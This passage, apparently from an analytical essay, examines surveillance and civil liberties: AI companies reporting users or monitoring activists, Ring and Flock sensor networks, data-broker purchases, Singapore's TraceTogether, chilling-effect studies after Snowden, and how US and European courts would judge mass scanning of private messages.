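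Registering the computer clusters used to train AI would affect more people as training needs less computation. A run of 10^26 operations takes about 32,000 H100 chips for 90 days. If better methods cut the computation needed for a given level of ability sixfold each year, the same ability would need about 900 chips after two years and 25 after four. A register of 32,000-chip clusters affects a handful of companies, but one that included 25-chip clusters would also cover universities, hospitals and small businesses. Eventually, governments would have to let dangerous models go unnoticed or start inspecting ordinary people's computers.

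### Confidentiality and warrants

Altman said in 2025 that conversations with an AI should have the same kind of privacy as conversations with a doctor or lawyer. That privacy has exceptions. In *Smith v. Jones* (1999), the Supreme Court of Canada let a psychiatrist hired by the defence disclose an accused man's plan to kill. The court considered whether there was a clear risk to an identifiable person or group, whether the harm would be death or serious injury, and whether the danger was imminent.

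OpenAI's threshold is similar, so the comparison does not rule out reports to the police. But a psychiatrist hears what a few patients choose to say, whereas OpenAI's software looks for suspicious signs among hundreds of millions of users, many of whom may not realise that a stranger could read what they write.

The police would normally need a warrant to read these conversations, but a company can search its own service and report what it finds without one. In the United States, the constitutional protection against unreasonable searches restricts the government, not private companies. If a law required companies to search, courts might treat them as agents of the police and apply the same limits. Sharon Polsky, a Canadian privacy advocate, asks in BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy* how far private companies "should be compelled to work on behalf of the state".

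Critics also complain that OpenAI shares too little. Weichel (2026), in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*, reports that the company refused to give Van Rootselaar's conversations to British Columbia's government. A company that decides when to report users and what to release afterwards controls much of the evidence about its own mistakes.

### Information-sharing and the monitoring of activists

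AI companies may also want to exchange information with the police for their own protection. Boguslaw (2026), in *AI Seeks Government-Sanctioned Spying on Dissenters*, an article in The American Prospect, reports that industry groups want the US government to designate AI as critical infrastructure, like dams and hospitals. AI companies and federal law enforcement would then exchange more information about Americans. Boguslaw's unnamed sources say the designation would serve largely to increase surveillance of individual critics of AI. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, says it supports the designation because nearly every other critical sector now depends on AI. Both could be right, because a channel set up to share warnings of attacks on data centres could also be used to share the names of people who protest outside them.

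The magazine had already reported on Anthropic, which earlier in the year had refused to let the US military use its models for mass domestic surveillance. *Anthropic Is Building a Predictive Surveillance System to Monitor Activists* (Boguslaw, 2026) cites job postings and interviews with senior security officials at the company. They describe how Anthropic monitors activists near its executives and protests near its property, and tries to predict incidents. In some cases Anthropic reports suspects to the police before any crime has been committed. The company did not respond to the magazine's request for comment.

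This monitoring protects staff and buildings, a different purpose from checking Claude conversations for misuse. Any company may protect its employees from threats, and some threats justify calling the police. But a company that watches its critics has an interest in treating them as dangerous, and it has no such interest when it reviews an ordinary user. An activist whom a company reports to the police may never find out, whereas a banned ChatGPT user learns of the ban and can appeal.

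## Tracing how commercial sensors become tools of the state

Chatbot conversations are one kind of record that companies keep and the police may want. Doorbell cameras, number-plate readers, smart glasses and phones also record people. Customers usually buy these devices for everyday reasons, so the devices can spread without any government proposing a surveillance system.

Bostrom suggests that society might drift towards "total social transparency" without any great shock, because collecting information keeps getting easier and people find it convenient to allow. One more "turn of the screw" would then produce the High-tech Panopticon. In a report declassified in 2023, advisers to the US Director of National Intelligence wrote that the government could never have forced billions of people to carry tracking devices, but that smartphones and connected cars had achieved the same result without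 its help.

### From convenience to police evidence

Normalisation is the process by which people come to treat a once unusual kind of monitoring as ordinary. With commercial sensors it tends to go like this:

1. Customers buy a device because it is convenient or makes them feel safer.
2. The device becomes so common that its records cover much of a town.
3. It sends those records to the company's servers.
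4. The company adds new ways to analyse them through software updates.
5. The police get access by asking, by paying or through a court order.

Central storage makes the later steps much easier. When a shop kept its own videotapes, an officer had to visit the shop, and the owner might already have recorded over them. Once thousands of cameras send video to one company, a single search can cover them all. Software updates then change what the device does after people have bought it. Critics call this function creep, the use of a system for purposes other than its original one.

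### Ring doorbells

Ring's founder began selling an internet-connected doorbell in 2013 so that people could see on their phones who was at the door. Amazon bought the company in 2018. Ring stores recordings on its servers for subscribers. Subscribers can turn on end-to-end encryption, which stops Ring from viewing the video, but they lose many of the features they pay for.

By July 2022, more than 2,100 American police and other public safety agencies had joined Ring's Neighbors app, through which police could ask camera owners for footage. Owners could refuse, but Amazon told a senator that it had given police footage without the owner's permission 11 times that year, in what it judged to be emergencies. Ring closed the request tool in January 2024.

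Little more than a year later, Ring changed course. In 2025 it arranged for the police to request footage through Axon, a company that makes body cameras and Tasers. In October it announced a partnership with Flock, a number-plate reader company (Techdirt, *Ring, Flock Safety Join Forces To Expand Law Enforcement Surveillance Networks*, 2025). Ring also introduced Search Party, which uses AI to look for lost dogs in recordings from nearby cameras and was on by default for many owners. In December it added a feature that recognises familiar faces, which owners had to turn on.

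Ring presumably expected viewers to like Search Party, since it advertised the feature during the Super Bowl in February 2026, when 30 seconds of airtime cost as much as $8 million. Many viewers realised that a network that could find a dog might also find a person. Techdirt's *Ring's Super Bowl Ad Generates So Much Backlash* (2026) describes how Ring cancelled the Flock partnership within days. The companies said the connection had never gone live and no customer's video had reached Flock. *Why Are People Getting Rid Of Their Ring Doorbell Cameras?* (Kenney, 2026) reports that some owners were getting rid of their cameras by June. Public pressure had closed one route for video to reach the police, but the cancellation did not affect Ring's arrangement with Axon.

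### Flock number-plate readers

Flock Safety started in Atlanta in 2017 and sold many of its early cameras to neighbourhood associations worried about burglary. Each camera photographs passing vehicles and records the plate, place, time and details such as colour. Flock normally keeps the data for 30 days. Thousands of police agencies can search the data and share it across jurisdictions, according to *Amid public backlash, surveillance tech company Flock announces platform changes* (Rankin and Lauer, 2026). A town that pays for 20 cameras can therefore search a vast number of others, and distant police forces may be able to look up the town's residents.

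The police credit the readers with helping to find missing people and suspects in violent crimes. Like live facial recognition, the readers work best when the police already know whom they are looking for.

Flock has added new functions to its sensors. Police can now search its cameras for people and keywords as well as license plates. In October 2025 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, warned that the company's gunshot-detecting microphones would also start listening for human voices in distress. Flock ended its trial of the feature in July 2026, according to Techdirt's *Victory! Flock Ends Rollout Of Audio “Distress Detection” Of Human Voices* (2026).

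By then many cities were turning against the company, partly because officers had used the system for personal searches and partly because of immigration enforcement. TechSpot's *Cities are dropping Flock's surveillance cameras at a record pace* (2026) reports that Secure Justice, a group that campaigns against surveillance, counted 214 cities and counties that had dropped Flock since 2021, 165 of them in 2026 and 90 in August alone. The group's *Flock Termination Tracker* includes suspensions, so some of these places may return to Flock.

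Flock replied that new city partnerships had outpaced non-renewals by about ten to one in 2026, and that more than 5,000 communities used its products. Flock and Secure Justice are probably counting differently, because otherwise the company would have gained about 1,650 cities, a third of its total, in eight months. *Flock is laying off 28% of its staff* (Primack, 2026) reports that voluntary departures in October reduced the company's staff of about 1,600 by 18%, and that on 2 December it announced it would lay off 28% of the rest. That would leave about 940 people at a company that investors had valued at $8.4 billion in April.

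This is strong evidence that people can reverse the drift Bostrom describes. Critics of Flock come from across the political spectrum, and a city council can end a contract with one vote. *Cities are kicking out Flock. The surveillance might be here to stay* (Centers, 2026) reports that in August Tempe, Arizona, shut off all 33 of its Flock readers and said it would not hire another company to replace them.

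But cameras sometimes keep recording after a contract ends. *Flock Won't Take No For An Answer, Keeps Cameras In Service* (Hughes, 2026) reports that some police departments had to unplug or take down cameras themselves after Flock ignored requests to remove them. A council's vote also may not affect the cameras Flock sells to shops, hospitals, places of worship and homeowners' associations, and other companies sell plate readers too. Flock Safety said in *An Important Update on Our Team* that it would refocus on drones, responsible plate reading and community safety, so it may replace some of the fixed cameras people objected to with camera drones.

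### Camera glasses and listening wearables

Camera glasses resemble Bostrom's "freedom tag" more than any other consumer product does, because they go wherever the wearer goes, including into other people's homes. Google's version, Glass, reached its first users in 2013. Some bars banned it, people called its wearers "Glassholes", and Google stopped selling it to consumers in 2015.

Meta and the eyewear company EssilorLuxottica had more success with glasses that look like ordinary Ray-Bans. EssilorLuxottica said it sold more than seven million pairs of smart glasses in 2025. A small light shows when the camera is recording, though people may miss it and some owners have disabled it. The glasses are still far from continuous surveillance, because their batteries last hours and they usually record short clips.

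In April 2025, after many people had already bought its smart glasses, Meta removed the option to stop it from storing recordings of what users say to the glasses' assistant. Customers could still delete recordings afterwards. In 2024, two Harvard students had shown that they could stream video from the glasses to face-search software and find strangers' names and addresses within minutes. The New York Times reported in February 2026 that Meta was planning a facial recognition feature for the glasses. Civil liberties groups objected that it would end anonymity in public.

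Some wearables capture audio but not video. Amazon agreed in July 2025 to buy Bee, whose wristband transcribes the wearer's conversations. That autumn a company called Friend spent more than $1 million advertising its listening pendant in the New York subway, and people covered many of the posters with graffiti about surveillance. The graffiti shows that some New Yorkers strongly disliked the idea, but not how many.

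The police can already obtain recordings like these through the courts. In a murder investigation in Arkansas, they served Amazon with a warrant for recordings from a suspect's Echo speaker. Amazon resisted until the suspect agreed to release them in 2017, and prosecutors later dropped the case. The speaker was meant to record only after detecting its wake word, so it would have missed most conversations and given investigators far less than a device that transcribes all day.

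### Cables that detect footsteps

Few people would notice a sensor made from a fibre-optic cable under the street. *Informing research priorities for distributed acoustic sensing* (Dalgleish, Mestre and colleagues, 2026) explains how such a sensor works. A machine at one end of the cable sends pulses of light down the glass, and tiny imperfections reflect some of the light back. Vibrations slightly stretch or squeeze the fibre, which alters the reflections. Software can use these changes to estimate where along the cable a disturbance occurred and often what caused it, such as a car or a falling tree.

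Engineers have used fibre-optic sensing to track whales, monitor pipelines and find more than 100 water leaks in England. Security companies sell it to detect intruders. In experiments, researchers have recovered speech from fibre close to the speaker, especially when they arranged it to pick up sound. A cable buried in a street is much better at detecting vehicles, digging and footsteps than speech. A 50-kilometre cable can generate about 85 terabytes of data a day, although engineers can store less by reducing the detail.

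Commercial fibre sensing can skip the first two steps of normalisation because the cables are already in the ground. Residents don't have to buy anything, and an unused cable needs equipment only at its end to become a sensor.

Dalgleish and colleagues convened a citizens' panel to advise on research into fibre sensing. Its 48 members lived near a research cable, within 2 kilometres of it in Hampshire or 500 metres in London. The organisers excluded anyone who already knew about the technology and paid each member £220. Over 11 hours in May and June 2025, members questioned researchers, imagined future societies that used the technology, and walked near the cable or studied maps of it. The organisers introduced the technology with examples from the sea to avoid steering members towards particular uses in cities. People from lower social grades were underrepresented, as were ethnic minorities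 in Hampshire.

The panel voted on research priorities, so it did not formally accept or reject any use. In the final vote, 19 members chose questions about governance and costs, ten chose the environment, and four chose surveillance and crime. In discussion, many members liked monitoring wildlife or noise but were much more worried about the technology tracking individuals, and several doubted that it would add anything to existing cameras.

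The four votes do not show that members were unconcerned about surveillance. Dalgleish and colleagues suggest that some members took a vote for surveillance research to mean support for developing surveillance, when it could also have meant research into safeguards. Others seemed resigned, including one who said "You can't stop it anyway" about new technology in general.

### Buying what would otherwise need a warrant

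A weather app may contain an advertising company's code, which collects the phone's location. The company sells the data to a broker, who combines it with data from other apps and sells it on. The buyer may be a retailer deciding where to open a shop, or it may be a government agency.

In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the US Supreme Court held that the police generally need a warrant to make a phone company hand over a week or more of a customer's location records. Some government lawyers argue that the ruling limits what agencies can demand but not what they can buy. The Defense Intelligence Agency took this view in 2021, when it told a senator that its staff had searched purchased location data about Americans five times in two and a half years. The agency's own rules kept its use far short of mass surveillance, but other agencies used such data more heavily. In April 2024 the House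 of Representatives voted 219 to 199 to require a court order for many of these purchases, but the Senate did not pass the bill.

In The Intercept's *The AI Doomsday Future Is Not Inevitable* (2026), the journalist Jason Koebler calls government reliance on surveillance contractors "a way to sidestep warrant requirements". An agency that buys data does not have to show a judge why it needs a particular person's movements. Defenders reply that it would be odd to forbid the police to buy what any advertiser can, but the police, unlike advertisers, can arrest people.

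Brokers often remove names, but this protects people less than it seems to. In 2013 Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye and colleagues studied the phone records of 1.5 million people and found that four points, each a place and a time, were enough to single out 95% of them. Someone who knew four such points for a person could usually find the rest of that person's movements in the records.

Until recently, analysts needed time and skill to combine files from different brokers. A language model can turn a plain-language question into a database search, read messy text and suggest which records belong to the same person, and the cost of doing this keeps falling. Patel (2026) warns in *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole* that the Pentagon's access to commercial models gives it a powerful tool that it could use against Americans.

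The same tool could help to stop an attack. If an inspector found an illegal laboratory in a warehouse, an agent could find out, perhaps within minutes, which phones had spent nights there and where else they had been. But with such a specific lead, the agent could often persuade a judge to approve the search. Buying the data makes the most difference when the agency has no such lead, and searches without a lead produce the most false alarms.

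### TraceTogether

Singapore's government launched TraceTogether, a contact-tracing app, in March 2020. The app used Bluetooth to record which other users were nearby. It kept the records on the user's phone for 25 days and uploaded them only if the user caught COVID-19 and health officials asked for them. Ministers told the public that officials would use the data only for contact tracing.

On 4 January 2021 a minister told parliament that the police could obtain the data for criminal investigations. Singapore's Criminal Procedure Code had allowed this from the start, because it lets the police demand almost any information relevant to a case. They had already used the power once, in a murder investigation. By then about 78% of residents were using the app or a small token that did the same job.

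After a public outcry, the government admitted its error, and in February parliament restricted police use of the data to seven categories of serious crime, including murder, terrorism and kidnapping. The government shut the system down in 2023 and deleted the data, except for the records from the murder case. The function creep was limited and partly reversed, but people had decided whether to join based on a promise that existing law contradicted.

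Researchers had seen the danger. In *Tracing app technology*, Afroogh, Esmalian and colleagues (2022) reviewed 97 papers on the ethics of contact tracing and classed 16 of them under government surveillance, a theme that included "surveillance creep". The guidelines they reviewed called for temporary, voluntary systems that collect as little data as possible. Some other countries kept the record of contacts on people's own phones, which left the authorities much less data to request.

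### Whether using a device means accepting surveillance

Companies can point out that nobody has to buy a doorbell camera, and that people who say they value privacy often give it up for very little. The economists Susan Athey, Christian Catalini and Catherine Tucker offered students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology free pizza in return for their friends' email addresses. Most students handed them over, including many who had said they cared about privacy. This is good evidence that surveys exaggerate how much people will do to protect their data, although the addresses belonged to the students' friends, who got no pizza and had no say in the exchange.

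A doorbell camera raises the same problem, because it also records neighbours and the postman, who cannot agree to it. In 2021 an English judge ruled that a man had broken data protection law with his Ring cameras, partly because they could pick up his neighbour's conversations.

Many people refuse tracking when refusing is easy. Since 2021 Apple has required iPhone apps to ask permission before tracking users across other companies' apps and websites, and most people say no. The same people had put up with much of this tracking when it happened by default.

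Other people don't understand what they are agreeing to, or see no point in objecting. In a 2023 survey by the Pew Research Center, 67% of Americans said they understood little or nothing about what companies did with their data. In 2015 Joseph Turow, Michael Hennessy and Nora Draper found that 58% of Americans wanted control over what marketers could learn about them but had accepted that they had little. People who knew more about marketing practices were more likely to be resigned in this way, so better information alone would not solve the problem. In Singapore, many people joined TraceTogether after the government announced that they would need it to enter public places.

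Buying a device therefore shows that people want what it does for them, but it is little evidence of whether they accept police use of its records. The arguments over Ring and Flock are better evidence, because people had learned about that use and had a practical way to object. Many did object, but thousands of communities kept their plate readers, and some residents surely want them.

### Early signs

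A reader can look for these signs before the police have access to a new device:

- The device stops working properly if its owner keeps the recordings at home. This suggests that the company wants to hold the data itself.
- A new feature arrives already switched on, with an example that is hard to dislike, such as a lost dog. It helps to ask what else the same search could find.
- A minister or company promises to use the data for one purpose only, but no law overrides the general power of the police to demand it.
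- The contract lets outside agencies search the data, or lets the company sell it. A local decision may then have national effects.
- Most of the people recorded are not customers, so they never see the terms or get a chance to refuse.
- The contract does not say who will remove the sensors, by what date, and what will happen to the stored data.

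## Assessing the cost to liberty when the rules are followed

Many people who objected to Ring and Flock worried about what the police might do with the records. But people may lose some liberty even when a government runs a monitoring system exactly as it promised, so that no officer looks up a former partner, no minister spies on the opposition, and the right person approves every search.

The American telephone records programme came fairly close to following its rules. Medine told Congress that the oversight board had seen no evidence of bad faith, and that the NSA broke the rules because the programme was so complex and vast. The board still concluded that the law did not authorise the programme, because records of nearly everybody's calls could not all be "relevant" to an FBI investigation.

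### Four kinds of harm

People can lose control over information about themselves. The law professor Daniel Solove describes this in *"I've Got Nothing to Hide" and Other Misunderstandings of Privacy* (2007), comparing government databases to the court in Kafka's *The Trial*, which gathers facts about a man and won't tell him what they are or how it will use them. Facts that are harmless on their own can also reveal something private when combined. Someone who buys a book about cancer and then a wig has probably disclosed an illness.

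To isolate any harm from losing control over personal information, imagine that an analyst with a valid court order reads a woman's messages about her miscarriage, sees that she is no threat, deletes them and tells nobody. She never finds out, so she doesn't change her behaviour, and she suffers no penalty. If the analyst has harmed her, it is by learning something she chose to tell only her sister. Readers who see no harm here probably don't value control over information for its own sake.

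A second harm is the chilling effect. In *The Dangers of Surveillance* (2013), the law professor Neil Richards argues that people need to read, think and talk in private while working out what they believe, and that those who feel watched drift towards conventional opinions. This can happen even when nobody is collecting data. If a library put up a sign falsely claiming that the police receive a list of every loan, some students would not borrow books on jihad.

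Republican philosophers (unrelated to the American party) are concerned with domination, or being subject to someone else's unchecked power. Philip Pettit argues in *Republicanism* (1997) that a slave with a kind master is still unfree, because the master could interfere at any time. In 2013 the historian Quentin Skinner applied the idea to email, arguing that people lose liberty because someone has the power to read their messages, whether or not anyone does.

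Bostrom's proposal to build the Panopticon early and leave it mostly switched off is a good test of this view. Suppose the system is completely off, the president alone can turn it on for any reason, and everybody rightly trusts her. The system has collected no data and caused no fear or accusations, but people have privacy only because she is a decent person. If she needed a court's agreement to turn it on, they would be less dominated, even with the same cameras in place.

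Finally, monitoring harms the people it wrongly flags. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued in *Principle, Policy, Procedure* that punishing an innocent person is an injustice in addition to the suffering it causes. He thought the state must give this injustice proper weight when choosing procedures, though it need not pay for the most accurate ones possible. A man who streams his whole life online may have no complaint about privacy, but he is still wronged if a carefully supervised system mistakes his cooking for bomb-making and the police hold him for two days.

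In 2004 the FBI wrongly matched a fingerprint from the Madrid train bombings to Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon, and jailed him for two weeks. A system that raises 1,000 false alarms for every real one would cast suspicion on many more innocent people, though most of them would never be jailed.

### What happened to Wikipedia traffic after Snowden

Researchers have studied the chilling effect more than the other harms because it changes what people do. The best-known study, Penney's *Chilling Effects*, tested whether people read less about sensitive subjects after Snowden's disclosures in June 2013.

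Penney chose 48 Wikipedia articles on subjects that the US Department of Homeland Security said it tracked on social media, such as "jihad" and "extremism". He followed their traffic over 32 months around the first disclosure, as Techdirt's *The Chilling Effect Of Mass Surveillance Quantified* explains. He used an interrupted time series, which involves fitting one trend to the months before an event and another to the months after it, then checking for a sudden drop or a change of direction between them.

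Monthly views had risen from 2.2 million to 3 million before the disclosures and fell below 2 million afterwards, according to The Next Web (2016). Citizen Lab's *Chilling Effects* (2016) puts the drop at nearly 30%, with a larger drop for the topics that survey respondents considered most sensitive. The Intercept (2016) puts it at 20%. The two figures probably have different baselines, since traffic just before the disclosures was well above its earlier average.

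Another explanation, from an article reposted by Strategic Study India (2016), is that readers may have become less curious about terrorism because news about the NSA dominated the headlines for months. The larger drop for sensitive topics is some evidence against this. But the Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013, two months before the disclosures, probably sent many people to articles about terrorism, and some of that traffic would have disappeared anyway. Penney also compared the articles with others on less sensitive subjects, which helps rule out a general fall in Wikipedia's traffic but can't rule out fading interest in terrorism.

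### Other studies of the chilling effect

*Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior*, first released in 2014 by Alex Marthews and the economist Catherine Tucker, examined Google searches over the same period. They took 282 search terms in the United States and ten other countries, and asked people to rate how likely each term was to get someone into trouble with the American government. They compared the change in searches for terms rated risky with the change for those rated harmless. Searches for the risky terms fell by roughly two points on Google's 100-point index of popularity.

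This effect is much smaller than Penney's. The harmless terms make the comparison more reliable, but the index shows only relative popularity, so we can't tell from it how many searches people stopped making. Both studies compare behavior before and after June 2013, so anything else that changed that month could have biased both results.

An experiment can avoid this problem by assigning people at random. Elizabeth Stoycheff, a communication researcher, showed 255 Americans an invented Facebook post about air strikes on Islamic State, after reminding some of them that the NSA monitors what people do online. In her 2016 paper, the reminder made some participants less willing to express views they thought were unpopular, mainly those who considered the surveillance justified. Approving of surveillance therefore does not seem to protect people from its effects. However, the sample was not representative,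 and participants said only what they would do about a made-up post. The result also depends on dividing a fairly small group in several ways, which makes a chance finding more likely.

Effects are larger in surveys. Penney later asked more than 1,200 American internet users how they would react to government monitoring, and 62% said they would be less likely to discuss certain topics online. But people often exaggerate such intentions. In 2015 Sören Preibusch, a researcher at Microsoft, reported that the public's actual privacy behaviour had hardly changed since Snowden. However, he mainly studied whether people sought out privacy settings and tools, so he may have missed people who quietly avoided certain subjects.

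Together, these studies make it likely that news of surveillance deters some people from lawful reading and speech, at least for a while, but the size and duration of the effect are uncertain. None of the studies covers anything like a freedom tag, which would remind its wearer of the surveillance all day. Some of the Wikipedia readers who were deterred may have been plotters, which a supporter of surveillance would count as a success, but at any plausible base rate nearly all of them were innocent.

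### "Nothing to hide"

A common reply is that people who have done nothing wrong have nothing to fear. The crude form of this argument is easy to refute, because innocent people also want privacy, for example in the bathroom. Solove discusses a more serious version, in which only a few officials ever see the information and only lawbreakers have reason to worry. The American judge Richard Posner argued in 2005 that a computer can't invade anyone's privacy by sifting through messages, because it isn't conscious.

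Software would do nearly all the watching in the Panopticon, so the case for it depends on the argument that people needn't mind being watched by software. That argument would be convincing if no person ever saw the software's output, but then the software couldn't stop a plot. If the output can lead an officer to visit someone's home, people have to care how the software classifies them.

In 2021 a father in San Francisco photographed his toddler's swollen genitals because a nurse had asked for pictures. Google's software flagged the pictures as child abuse, though he hadn't known they would need explaining. The police investigated and cleared him, but Google still refused to restore his account, which held years of his emails and photographs.

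People also benefit from other people's privacy. Voters learn about corruption from officials who talk to journalists, and those officials may keep quiet if they think somebody will find out who they called.

The reply is partly right. A well-run system would probably leave most people's lives much as they were, and a critic who claims that it would ruin everyone's is exaggerating. But a small loss for each of 300 million people may still add up to a large one. The loss also falls unevenly, because a Muslim student who reads an article about jihad is more likely to worry about a police visit than a retired judge who reads the same article.

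### Whether surveillance could make people freer

Bostrom suggests that better social control could reduce crime, make harsh punishments less necessary and foster "a climate of trust" in which people try new social and economic activities. Crime also restricts freedom, so a woman who stays at home after dark out of fear would gain a good deal of freedom if the streets were reliably safe. Republican theorists should take this seriously, because in Pettit's theory a violent husband dominates his wife just as a government can dominate its citizens.

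If monitoring helped the police catch more criminals, courts could impose shorter sentences without lowering the average penalty per crime. If the police catch one burglar in 50 and courts imprison each for 50 months, the average penalty is one month per burglary. If the police caught every burglar, a sentence of one month would produce the same average. This might also deter more people, since criminologists generally find that the certainty of being caught matters more than the length of the sentence. But nothing would force a government to shorten its sentences after it installed the cameras.

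The evidence on trust is less encouraging. People in areas where the Stasi had more informers still trusted others less years after it closed. A defender of Bostrom could answer that informers make friends suspicious of each other, while a machine that monitors everyone alike might not. That may be so, but if people behave well only because they are being monitored, they learn little about whom they could trust without monitoring.

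Near-perfect enforcement would also apply to bad laws. The security researcher Moxie Marlinspike argued in 2013 that people sometimes discover a law is wrong because others have managed to break it. Sex between men was a crime in England until 1967, and if the police had caught every offender, far fewer people would have been free to show that the law was unjust.

Bostrom accepts that people who think everything they do is being recorded may become "more guarded and blandly conventional". Keeping a promise to use the system only against mass murder would mean giving up most of the system's other benefits, including the savings on policing.

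### The European test: proportionality

Judges have to weigh some of these harms against security. Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects private life and correspondence, and the European Court of Human Rights applies it in four steps:

1. Has the state interfered with someone's private life or correspondence?
2. Does a clear and public law allow the interference and set limits on it?
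3. Does the interference serve a legitimate aim, such as national security?
4. Is it "necessary in a democratic society", meaning that it answers a pressing need and is proportionate to it?

In *Big Brother Watch v. United Kingdom* (2021), campaigners and journalists challenged Britain's practice of tapping internet cables in bulk. The European Court of Human Rights refused to ban bulk interception. It gave governments wide discretion to decide whether they need such a system, but less over how they run it. The court found that the interference with privacy grows as a government moves from collecting messages to searching them, having analysts read them and using the results, so it wanted safeguards at every stage.

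Britain lost on the safeguards, so an analyst could have followed every British rule and still taken part in a violation. A government minister had approved the warrants instead of someone independent of the government. The applications did not say what categories of search terms the analysts would use, and the analysts could search for a particular person without special permission.

### The American test: reasonable search

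The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids "unreasonable" searches. A court first asks whether the government has carried out a search, which usually depends on whether it has intruded on something people reasonably expect to keep private. To carry out a search, the police normally need a warrant from a judge, who must find probable cause, meaning a fair probability that the search will turn up evidence of a crime. The warrant must specify what the police may search.

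For a long time, people had no such protection for records they had given to a company. The *Carpenter* ruling made an exception for phone location records, partly because the police could use them to trace anyone's past movements, including those of people they had never suspected.

In 2021, after Baltimore's trial of surveillance planes had ended, the Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, applied *Carpenter* to the program. The city argued that each person appeared only as a dot and that the planes did not fly at night. The court held, by eight votes to seven, that the police could still reconstruct people's movements over several days from the stored images, so using those images without a warrant was probably unconstitutional.

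The U.S. Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States* (2026) went further in June. In 2019 a man robbed a Virginia credit union of $195,000. With no suspect, the police obtained a "geofence" warrant, which required Google to provide data about phones within 150 metres of the building around the time of the robbery. Google first gave them anonymous records for 19 users. The police then asked for two hours of movements for nine of them, and finally for the names of three. One was Okello Chatrie, whom prosecutors charged with the robbery.

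The government argued that two hours of data was too little to count as a search, and that Chatrie had chosen to turn on Google's location service. Six of the nine justices disagreed, although one of them, Neil Gorsuch, would have treated the data as Chatrie's property. The majority noted that even a short record can reveal a visit to a psychiatrist or a political rally. It was more concerned that the police could pick any two hours from a record of everything, which gave the government "a virtual panopticon". This is close to Pettit's argument, because the court judged the power the police had as well as how much of it they used.

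The court also repeated that a search "is not to be made legal by what it turns up". The government therefore can't defend a monitoring programme in an American court just by pointing to the plots it has stopped.

The justices did not decide whether the warrant was valid. The Fourth Circuit will hear arguments on that question on 9 December 2026, according to Reason's *The Fourth Circuit Returns to Chatrie* (2026). Another appeals court, the Fifth Circuit, has already held that geofence warrants can never be valid, and judges there are refusing to sign them. The law professor Orin Kerr disagrees, arguing in *Brief of Professor Orin S. Kerr as Amicus Curiae* (2026) that such a warrant can be lawful if it covers a small enough area and a short enough time.

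According to Just Security's *Fencing with Fourth Amendment*, Chatrie argued that Google had to check the records of all 500 million users to find the few who were near the credit union. He compared this to opening every safe deposit box in a bank because one held something illegal. If the courts accept the comparison, the effects would reach well beyond location data, and the police also couldn't ask Google who had searched for a particular poison before a murder.

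Chatrie himself may gain nothing from winning. American courts often admit evidence from an unconstitutional search if the police relied on a warrant in good faith. Timothy Carpenter won in the Supreme Court but later lost for a similar reason.

### Applying both tests to the scanning of private messages

Suppose a country of 300 million people passes a law to catch anyone planning to use a weapon that could kill thousands. Every messaging service must run government software on all private messages. Where messages are encrypted, the software runs on the sender's phone before encryption. Reviewers see the flagged messages without names, and can ask for a name if a message still looks serious. The police may not use the results for any other crime.

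In Europe the scheme would pass the first three steps fairly easily, provided the law was clear, but it would struggle with the fourth. British analysts searched intercepted messages for chosen terms, mainly to gather foreign intelligence, whereas this software would examine the meaning of everything people wrote at home. Encrypted messages would be a particular problem. In *Podchasov v. Russia* (2024), the European Court of Human Rights held that Russia could not make the messaging service Telegram decrypt messages if that meant weakening encryption for all its users. The government could argue that scanning messages before they are encrypted leaves the encryption intact, but the sender would still lose the confidentiality that encryption is supposed to provide.

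In the United States, companies forced to scan messages would probably count as government agents. In *Chatrie*, the Supreme Court mentioned emails as something people reasonably regard as their own even when a company stores them, so reading messages would almost certainly be a search.

The government's best answer would be to compare monitoring software to a drug-sniffing dog. In *Illinois v. Caballes* (2005), the Supreme Court held that a dog sniff of a car during a lawful traffic stop is not a search, because it reveals only illegal drugs, which nobody has a right to possess. Software that revealed only real plots might qualify for the same treatment. But the software has to interpret words that could also come from a novelist or a worried chemist, and each false alarm exposes an innocent person's message to a stranger.

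If the scanning is a search, the government needs a warrant or an exception. No judge could find probable cause to search 300 million people for 300 plotters. In the earlier calculation, about one flagged person in 1,000 was a plotter after the first stage and one in 12 after the second. Courts refuse to put a number on probable cause, but in 2003 the Supreme Court allowed the police to arrest all three men in a car that contained cocaine. One in 12 is well below one in three, so even a flag from the second stage might not justify searching someone's home.

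Both courts would care about many of the same facts:

| | Easier to defend | Harder to defend |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | Intelligence about a particular weapon or group | A general fear of future inventions |
| Duration | A few weeks, after which a court must approve any extension | Permanent |
| What the software looks for | Instructions that have almost no innocent use | Violent or suspicious language |
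| Accuracy | Independent tests show that most alarms are real | One alarm in 1,000 is real, or nobody knows |
| Alternatives | Checks on suppliers and known suspects have failed | The government has not tried them |
| Approval | A judge or other independent body | The minister who runs the system |

The scheme as described would probably fail in both places. A search that lasted a few weeks, looked for one known recipe and followed credible intelligence of an attack would have a much better chance, particularly in Europe.

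### How courts treat a huge but unlikely harm

A one-in-a-million chance each year of an attack that kills a billion people amounts to an average loss of 1,000 lives a year. Bostrom's argument relies on similar reasoning. Courts rarely multiply an attack's probability by its death toll. If they did, an official could justify almost anything by naming a large enough disaster.

In 1951 the US Supreme Court upheld the convictions of American Communist Party leaders for conspiring to advocate the overthrow of the government. It adopted a formula from a lower court that weighed the gravity of the evil, "discounted by its improbability". The party had little chance of carrying out a revolution, but under this formula a revolution would have been grave enough to justify the convictions. In 1969 the court adopted a much stricter test, under which the state can punish people for advocating violence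 only if their words are intended and likely to produce imminent lawless action.

When judges assess a search, they give some weight to the size of the threat but also look for limits on the intrusion. After the London bombings of 2005, police in New York began searching passengers' bags at subway stations without suspecting anyone in particular. A federal appeals court allowed the searches, although the city had no evidence of a specific plot. The searches were brief, and passengers who objected could walk away, which is easier than avoiding a system that scans every message.

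The European Union's Court of Justice is stricter about the evidence. In 2020 it held that a government may make telephone and internet companies keep everyone's traffic and location records only when it faces a serious threat to national security that is genuine and either present or foreseeable. The order must also be temporary. An unknown future technology would probably not meet this standard, which applies even though these records are less revealing than the messages themselves.

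American courts also let the police search without a warrant in an emergency, and *Chatrie* left that exception in place. It suits a search for a man who is about to release a virus, but not a danger that may last for decades, because a judge would then have time to consider a warrant.

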